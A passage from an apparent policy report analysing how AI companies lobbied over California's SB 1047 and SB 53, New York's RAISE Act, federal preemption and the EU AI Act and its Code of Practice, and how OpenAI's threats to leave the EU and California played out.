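OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill on August 21, after the amendments. In a letter to Wiener, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that a patchwork of state laws would hurt the United States in its competition with China (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon did not ask for a change to any particular clause. His objection applied to almost any state law on the subject, so Wiener could not have met it by amending the bill.

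Kwon also predicted that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. He gave no figures or examples, and he did not say that OpenAI would leave. A forecast about other people is weaker evidence than a threat, and getting it wrong has fewer consequences for the person making it.

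Wiener called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported. The bill would apply to any company offering services to Californians, wherever it was headquartered.

Wiener's reply answers the claim about incorporating elsewhere and most of the claim about engineers, who would gain little by following an employer to a state where the same duties applied. It doesn't answer Lofgren's other warning, because a company could still escape the bill by not offering a model in California. The better reply is that California is a very large market, and a company would have to give up its customers there to avoid a bill that Anthropic considered feasible to comply with.

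### The veto

California Governor Newsom vetoed the AI bill SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations".

Newsom's stated reasons differed from the companies'. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Taken literally, these are arguments for a broader law. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which applies only to the most powerful models and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies, so either he had changed his mind about size or it was never his main concern.

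He also noted in his message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. This suggests he was considering the industry's importance to the state, as the companies had hoped.

Opposition from other Democrats made it politically easier for Newsom to veto the bill. Eight members of Congress urged him to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to Fortune. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly that substantial problems remained even after the August amendments. Lobbyists may have persuaded some of these politicians, but OpenAI also quoted them as independent authorities, and it is hard to tell who was influencing whom. The companies' pressure probably mattered to Newsom, but the public record doesn't show that he would have signed the bill without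 it.

### SB 53 kept the paperwork

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI experts for recommendations. Wiener based SB 53 on those recommendations, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from his office. The law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in September 2025.

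| | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | No training while an unreasonable risk remains | Safety plan and means of shutdown in place | No restriction |
| Before release | No release while an unreasonable risk remains | Same | Publish a report on the model |
| Independent audit | Optional | Every year | None |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
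| Maximum first fine for a developer | 10% of development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, after harm or imminent risk | $1 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million in SB 1047 as passed to $1 million in SB 53. But the state can impose the SB 53 fine before anyone has been hurt, for example when a large developer fails to follow its own published plan.

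SB 53 comes close to the first half of what Anthropic requested in 2024. It requires companies to write and publish their own plans and to be honest about them. It also includes the 15-day deadline that legislators had refused Anthropic the year before.

But SB 53 requires less of AI companies on liability than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic wanted companies to share liability if a bad safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* explains that SB 53 focuses on transparency and does not contain SB 1047's liability rules. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic had warned that under transparency rules alone, a company could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

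Some opponents still objected to the lighter bill. OpenAI told Newsom that AI developers should have to comply only with federal standards. Andreessen Horowitz suggested that some California bills might violate the constitutional rule against states unfairly restricting interstate commerce. Both objected to state regulation itself, so weakening the bill further would not have satisfied them.

An industry lobbyist could fairly reply that the experts, not the companies, designed SB 53. The experts' recommendations give Newsom a reason for choosing transparency that is unrelated to campaign money. But the experts began their work only because he had vetoed the stricter bill.

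### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the bill would have banned a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. New York's governors often use the threat of a veto to get amendments. The final version has no ban on release. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of the original amounts.

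New York's law kept some provisions that California had dropped or never had. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. A company that only wanted the weakest possible law would not have asked for either provision.

Hochul requested the changes, and technology companies had lobbied against the bill while it was on her desk. They had often complained about conflicting state laws, and the rewrite moved New York's law much closer to California's. Hochul may have wanted to address that complaint rather than do the companies a favour. But California had already dropped its own ban, so New York could reduce the conflict only by copying a weaker law. After a large state adopts a weaker law, the argument for consistency favours weaker laws in other states too.

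Hochul was also under pressure from Washington. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws days before she signed the act, and the Leading the Future network had already announced its campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor. With so many people pressing for a weaker law, it isn't possible to say how much of the rewrite was due to the companies. The rewrite did remove the clause that could have stopped a release, as they wanted.

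### The attempts to override the states

Federal preemption of state AI laws would spare companies from having to weaken them one at a time. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to that year's large tax and spending bill. On July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. The vote was still a clear defeat for the industry, which could not hold its many Senate allies together. An attempt to attach preemption to the defense bill later that year also failed.

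Trump then turned to executive power, ordering the attorney general on December 11, 2025 to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC has argued at each step that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

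An order can have its intended effect even if it isn't legally sound. Colorado's 2024 AI law faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, and the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices, and EPIC says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may explain the change, but Governor Jared Polis had already expressed reservations about the old law when he signed it in 2024.

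Even a transparency bill failed in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed that large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and face lawsuits if they retaliated against whistleblowers. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. It is not known whether any company asked for the letter. Voters don't seem to have held the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary that June with 69.5% of the vote.

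In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried a narrower approach, releasing a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would also have put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. Fiefia, one of the signers, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

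The two representatives formally introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. But these are the main subjects of the frontier AI laws that states have passed.

In November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that states could keep rules stricter than the federal law. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which it would lose under a ceiling. Only states with weaker rules would have to change them. The industry would get much less than it asked for, because a national minimum would not give developers a single set of rules. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not accepted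 the change by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The Democrats' victory is the simplest explanation for this shift. Trahan no longer needs to offer as much to get a bill through the House, although she would still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

### How good is the case for one national rule?

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), made the industry's argument at a debate on December 1, 2026. He described online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently. He argued that these inconsistencies cost small businesses the most and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

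The volume of state AI legislation is a serious problem for a small company that sells across the country. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, of which 131 became law. Unlike Google, a startup can't employ a lawyer for each of them.

The argument that conflicting state laws burden small businesses is weaker against laws on frontier models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose similar duties, and both put the heaviest ones on very large companies. A developer that can spend $100 million on training can afford to file a safety plan in two states. Legislators who wanted to protect small businesses could override conflicting rules on chatbots or age checks without overriding the frontier laws.

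CCIA also estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, of which about $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. The estimate deserves little weight because it depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

The strength of the argument about China depends on what a law requires. A ban on release could delay an American model while Chinese competitors went ahead, which would be a real disadvantage even if the delay was justified. Publishing a safety plan takes staff time but doesn't delay a model. The argument is therefore strongest against provisions that have already been dropped, though companies still use it against those that remain.

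### Which provisions fell, and where

California and New York both dropped proposed bans on releasing risky AI models, along with the largest proposed fines. Both states kept requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents, as well as smaller fines, and California's law also protects whistleblowers. The industry failed to win blanket federal preemption of state AI laws, which was its main loss.

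In California and New York, the governor removed the ban, not the legislature. A company that loses in the legislature can still win by persuading one person, the governor, who may worry more than the average legislator about the state's economy and has a national reputation to think about. This doesn't always work. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

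A provision dropped in one state can also pass in another. SB 1047 would have required outside audits in California, but Newsom vetoed it, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them. In 2026 Illinois became the first state to mandate such audits, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop other states from adopting the same requirement, while Trahan's version would allow it.

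## Has lobbying weakened the European Union's AI Act?

Lobbying probably led the EU to drop some of the duties for general-purpose models that the European Parliament wanted in the AI Act. In 2026 companies also gained more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses. Yet the Act is stricter on models than the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which regulated AI only by its use.

The Act regulates uses and models separately. It bans a few uses and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall outside these risk categories, as Torchio and Goodger (2025) explain in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*.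 Their developers have transparency and copyright duties. Developers also have safety and security duties if a model poses "systemic risk", a classification based partly on the computing power used to train it.

The European Commission proposes EU laws. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each amend the proposal and have to agree on a final version. No single official can veto the law the way Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but a company that fails to persuade one institution can lobby the next.

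### Who got the meetings

Two campaign groups that oppose corporate influence on politics, Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, have supplied much of the evidence on this lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 (87%) were with companies and trade associations, 12 were with civil society, and one was with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put the corporate share for 2023 at 78%. The group published its first count in November, before the year ended, which may explain the difference.

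Members of the European Parliament reported 277 meetings on AI in 2023. Two-thirds were with industry, up from 56% over the previous four years. Meetings peaked in March, when the Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

These counts leave out unreported meetings, and they measure access, not influence. Officials writing rules for a new technology have good reason to talk to the people who build it, but hearing from industry seven times as often as from civil society is harder to justify.

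Nobody can say how much companies spent lobbying on the AI Act, because they declare their costs in the EU's transparency register without dividing them by law. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the technology sector's EU lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of the industry, reports in *Innovation or irrelevance* that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025. These totals are the groups' own sums, not official statistics. The same five companies reported about $18 million of federal lobbying in the United States in the third quarter of 2025, so they seem to spend roughly twice as much there as in the EU.

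### OpenAI's white paper

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried the Act would class general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained it through freedom of information requests and published it in Time with his article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The argument has some merit, because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and only the company that uses it for hiring knows that it is being used that way. Critics replied that this company is often much smaller than the developer and can't fix a bias that came from the training data.

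OpenAI also made narrower requests in the white paper. It asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It asked them to exempt some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to check, and to let providers update a system quickly for safety reasons without a lengthy new assessment.

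The text that Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't include the amendment or treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, told Perrigo.

She was right about those requests, but the June text was only Parliament's negotiating position. It also contained new duties for developers of "foundation models", powerful models that others can adapt to many purposes. OpenAI said it had supported the separate category. The company had exchanged heavier duties for lighter ones while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world, calling for regulation and briefly suggesting that OpenAI might leave Europe.

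It is also unclear how much of the change OpenAI caused. Google and Microsoft had made the same argument, and Axel Voss, a conservative member of the Parliament, publicly objected that the high-risk label would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views. This is quite possible, since officials had complained that the company never told them what good regulation would look like.

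### Three governments change the negotiations

Parliament's June text would have required developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on.

The large American companies responded with detailed rewrites. Meta sent member states a 134-page document that showed each institution's version of the law beside a column for "Meta's suggestion". Microsoft wanted to remove the references to independent experts, and the US government suggested that such experts "need only be 'sufficiently' independent". In October, negotiators considered a stricter tier for the most capable models. Google asked them to reject it, while Microsoft said the law should cover only the most capable models. Microsoft's paper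 was dated October 13, four days before the press reported the tiered approach, and Corporate Europe Observatory takes this timing as a sign that the company had inside information.

The bigger shock came on November 9, 2023, when representatives of several member states spoke against any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators reportedly left two hours early. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes the change to Germany, France and Italy, which it says were "under pressure from national AI companies".

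Later that month the three governments set out their position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an informal joint paper. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The only compulsory part would be a model card, a document describing a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the code over an observation period. The governments also opposed stricter rules for a top tier of models.

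Critics writing in Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, said the paper's proposal amounted to lofty principles with no external check. That was a little unfair, since the paper allowed for a public body that could check the model cards. But a developer could have broken the code for some time before anyone had the power to fine it.

### Did Mistral and Aleph Alpha persuade them?

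France's Mistral AI was a few months old and had 22 employees. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, had been the country's digital minister until 2022 and reportedly held Mistral shares worth €23 million. He wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models, though as a minister he had said that "we need more regulation". Germany's Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat.

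Stanislas Polu, founder of another French startup, gave the most direct testimony. After attending a dinner with President Macron and representatives of Mistral, he wrote that he had been able to "say something one week" and see Macron act on it the next. But he didn't say that this concerned the AI Act.

Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models. The three governments wrote almost the same thing. The similar wording is not enough to show that Aleph Alpha influenced them, because Microsoft had also used the phrase in March 2023, OpenAI had made the argument before that, and the Commission had originally designed the law that way.

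The governments also had their own motives. France wanted a national rival to OpenAI. In April 2023 an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press. The two startups probably found ministers already receptive and gave them a European reason to take a position that American companies had argued for less successfully.

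In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing is suggestive, but Mistral was a startup that needed computing power, so it had an obvious reason to make the deal anyway.

### What the companies got

Parliament and the governments agreed on the Act in December 2023 after 36 hours of negotiation. The table compares the main demands with the result.

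| Demand | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Adopted, but their models have separate duties |
| Don't class a system as high-risk because its output could pass for human work | OpenAI | Adopted |
| Exempt systems that only assist human decisions | OpenAI | Largely adopted |
| Don't require independent experts to check models | Microsoft | Adopted in the Act, though the Code of Practice later called for outside evaluation |
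| Drop the disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Rejected: developers must publish a summary of their training content |
| No stricter tier for the most capable models | Google, France, Germany, Italy | Rejected |
| Self-regulation of foundation models, with no sanctions at first | France, Germany, Italy | Mostly rejected: the duties are binding, but a voluntary code fills in the details |

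The companies had the most success on the definition of high-risk. The three governments did not get their main demands, but they helped to reduce the duties that remained. Corporate Europe Observatory says negotiators deleted most of what Parliament had wanted, including checks on fundamental rights, and left little beyond transparency for models below the top tier. At the time, only GPT-4 was above the computing threshold for that tier. A fixed threshold covers more models as developers train larger ones, so this concession mattered less each year.

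Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine" and credited late improvements. These comments may reflect successful lobbying, but they also suggest that Cédric O was wrong to warn that a law with binding duties for foundation models would prohibit European ones.

### Writing the Code of Practice

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the Act so late that they left developers' duties vague. Formal standards would have taken too long to write, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), so the Act provides for a Code of Practice that explains how to comply. Developers that sign the Code get a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Those that don't sign have the same legal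 duties but must show compliance in some other way.

This gave the developers leverage they hadn't had over the Act. A code that no large developer signed would have been close to useless, and refusing to sign was legal and would have done a developer little harm, so the threat to refuse was credible. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and it later refused to sign the final version. Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society participant said the drafters did not want to give the companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign", according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl.

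The Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code from September 2024, with about 1,000 participants giving feedback. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Nearly half of the reported invitees, fifteen in all, were American companies. About 350 other organisations were limited to larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones officials should answer. They got their own workshop only after the third of the four drafts.

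Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. They did in the large meetings, but the developers also had meetings of their own. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain considered this a compromise, since the Act didn't oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. The final stage is harder to defend. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting neared its end. Torchio and Goodger, who think the Commission mostly managed the process well, also found that the process became less transparent in the last months.

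The campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. The lead firm, Wavestone, helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Their summaries could have left things out, but nobody has shown that they did. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest.

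### From the second draft to the final Code

The second draft divided risks into those that developers had to assess, such as nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and others that they only had to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional group. The drafters did so in the third draft, published in March 2025.

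The same draft softened the copyright rules. Developers would make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about datasets bought from others, rather than check whether those datasets respected copyright. The draft also replaced a ban on uses of a model that infringe copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Google and Microsoft had objected that the earlier rules would make them prove their innocence.

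The companies made these requests in writing and the changes followed within months, so this evidence is about as strong as the evidence on Anthropic and SB 1047. The companies did have a legal argument. SP ČR (2025), the Czech industry confederation, welcomed the third draft but said that the Code "should not exceed" the Act. That is a sensible limit on a document meant to explain a law, but it doesn't justify making the assessment of discrimination risks optional, because the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights.

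Making a risk optional would also have limited outside evaluation, because evaluators would examine only the risks that the developer had itself identified, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). Members of the European Parliament also objected. In June, Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu joined more than 40 academics and organisations in warning the Commission that developers had "drastically scaled back" transparency and safety testing, according to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*.

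The final Code of July 2025 reversed part of the retreat. Torchio and Goodger report that it dropped the division into mandatory and optional risks. Developers must consider fundamental rights, although discrimination isn't listed. The Code also kept outside evaluation of new models with systemic risk, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. It still puts much of the burden of proof on developers for copyright, though mainly for material they collect by crawling the web.

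But the drafters removed the protection for whistleblowers, and developers need to give regulators their full safety report only when they release a model. Customers may therefore have a model before any official has read that it poses an unacceptable danger. The Commission's AI Office also promised signatories a year's grace and more leniency on fines. This is close to the initial period without sanctions that France, Germany and Italy wanted in 2023.

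### "Stop the clock"

By 2025 the US government was backing the companies. In February Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation as "excessive", and the Trump administration threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. Euronews (2025) reported that in April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the Mission also used the letter to press for a pause in implementing the Act.

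European companies then asked for a pause themselves. On July 3 the heads of 46 companies and associations, including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, published an open letter asking for a "two-year clock-stop". The pause would cover both the duties on general-purpose models due in August 2025 and the high-risk duties due in August 2026 (Euronews, 2025). They wrote that complex rules threatened "the ability of all industries to deploy AI" (The Star, *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, 2025). Signatories such as Airbus and Lufthansa were harder to dismiss as foreign giants protecting a monopoly. Until then, mainly American technology companies had lobbied against the Act (heise online, *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*).

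The Commission refused a general grace period "at this stage", according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August. But on November 19 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package called the AI Omnibus. Parliament approved the package in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The package entered into force on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. The dates below come from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, and the law firm CMS.

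| Duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | None |

The signatories got a shorter delay than the two years they asked for, and only for the high-risk duties. The delay mainly helped companies that build AI into products or sell it for uses such as recruitment. Frontier developers gained little from it in their work on models. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter by banning AI tools that create nude images of people without their consent.

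### Were the standards simply late?

The official explanation for the delay is late preparation, not lobbying. Companies were supposed to follow technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and the EU had asked two private European bodies to write those standards. The law firm Freshfields says they were not going to be ready by August 2026. CMS, another law firm, adds that official guidance was late and that member states were slow to set up enforcement authorities. Law firms work for the companies that wanted a delay, but it is easy to check whether a standard is missing. Without one, a company would have had to guess what a regulator would accept.

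The Commission also said in June 2025, before the open letter appeared, that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that Poland and the Czech Republic were already asking for a delay.

The best evidence for this explanation is that the EU postponed only one of the two sets of duties. The executives asked for the same pause on both, and the US government had also pressed for a pause. The duties on general-purpose models went ahead after the Code was finished three weeks before the deadline, but the EU postponed those on high-risk systems, for which the standards were missing. If pressure alone had decided the outcome, the duties on general-purpose models would have been more likely to be delayed,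 because they mattered most to the American companies.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl disagree. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* page on the dispute, they describe the Commission's wider package, which also reopens privacy law, as largely the result of lobbying by technology companies. They mainly argue that the Commission adopted the industry's messages. The Commission does talk about simplification and competitiveness as the companies do, but it has proposed ten such packages, on subjects from farming to defence, so the AI companies were at most one influence on a much broader policy.

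Lobbying could still have affected how the EU responded to the missing standards. The EU could have issued interim guidance, as it had done with the Code, or postponed the duties only until the standards were ready. Instead, the Omnibus sets fixed dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready a year earlier. Fixed dates are a reasonable choice because they make planning easier, but they also suit companies that would rather comply later.

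The standards give companies another chance to shape the rules. An anonymous participant in technology standard-setting told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large companies can put in the hours it takes, and that consultants can join without naming their clients. This single account doesn't show that anyone slowed the work down. But companies that help write the standards influence what the high-risk duties will require in practice, and the Omnibus has given them more time to do so.

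## Which AI companies have threatened to leave, and what followed?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company might stop operating in the European Union, and in 2025 its executives reportedly discussed leaving California. OpenAI stayed in both places. Meta and Apple withheld AI products from European customers, in some cases for many months, but blamed privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act. No company moved its head office or its model development to another country in any of these cases.

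### OpenAI and the EU, May 2023

Sam Altman made the best-known threat on May 24, 2023, on the sidelines of a panel discussion in London. He was talking about the duties OpenAI would face if the AI Act classed systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Perrigo reported his words in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023): "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating." Altman added that OpenAI would try, but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". Eight days earlier he had asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, so he wasn't objecting to strict regulation as such.

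Taken literally, this is barely a threat, because a company that can't obey a law has to stop doing whatever the law covers. The Decoder's *AI overregulation* (2023) made this point, adding that OpenAI had never planned to leave such a large market to Google. But Altman was touring Europe and meeting the officials working on the law, and some politicians took his statement as a threat. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, used the word "blackmailed". Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, said that the rules protected citizens' security and well-being and that "this cannot be bargained", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023).

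Altman reversed himself two days after the London event. He tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave".

Breton had good reason to treat Altman's remark as a bluff. OpenAI would have lost a great deal by leaving, because ChatGPT was six months old and Google was trying to catch up with it. Altman also didn't name a requirement that OpenAI couldn't meet, and he gave no date or cost.

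The text that Parliament approved in June left out the default high-risk label. Altman's bluff may have contributed to that change, but it came too late to have started it. OpenAI had been lobbying for the change since 2022, and Altman apparently already expected it. On the day of the threat, he told Reuters that the current draft was too strict and that "we have heard it's going to get pulled back".

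The EU dropped the default high-risk label, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have left over it. The EU could enforce the separate duties for general-purpose models from August 2026. That month, OpenAI had published the required summary of training content for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Three years after Altman spoke of complying or leaving, OpenAI was still in Europe and had complied only in part.

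### OpenAI and California, September 2025

The dispute in California was about charity law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm. In 2025 it wanted to restructure so that investors could own shares in a new for-profit company. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing the plan and could sue or set conditions. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labour unions wanted to block it.

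That September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state stood in the way. Its unnamed sources called the move a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025). OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be a Californian company and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). Altman had used the same phrase about Europe. The report and the denial may both be true, since executives can discuss a move without planning one.

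It is also unclear whether OpenAI wanted the state to hear about the discussions. A company can use a leak to make a threat it would rather not make in public, but a leak can also come from an insider who thinks the idea is bad.

Moving its head office out of California would probably not have freed OpenAI from the review. California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, so OpenAI would have had to give up much more than its head office there to escape his oversight. Delaware's attorney general would still have been involved, since OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. The move could, however, have hurt California through lost jobs and taxes.

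On October 27, about seven weeks after the Journal's report, Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. In the agreement (California Attorney General, 2025), OpenAI promises to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the new company in California, subject to the nonprofit's mission and the boards' legal duties under Delaware law. OpenAI must also give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. Bonta could hire experts to review the move at OpenAI's expense, but the agreement doesn't expressly give him a veto.

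Bonta also secured safety terms. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, and the committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The nonprofit keeps control of the company, although OpenAI had already conceded this in May, four months before the Journal's report.

Critics thought the terms were too weak. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not explained how the nonprofit would stay independent of a company in which it held a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition cited new evidence from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

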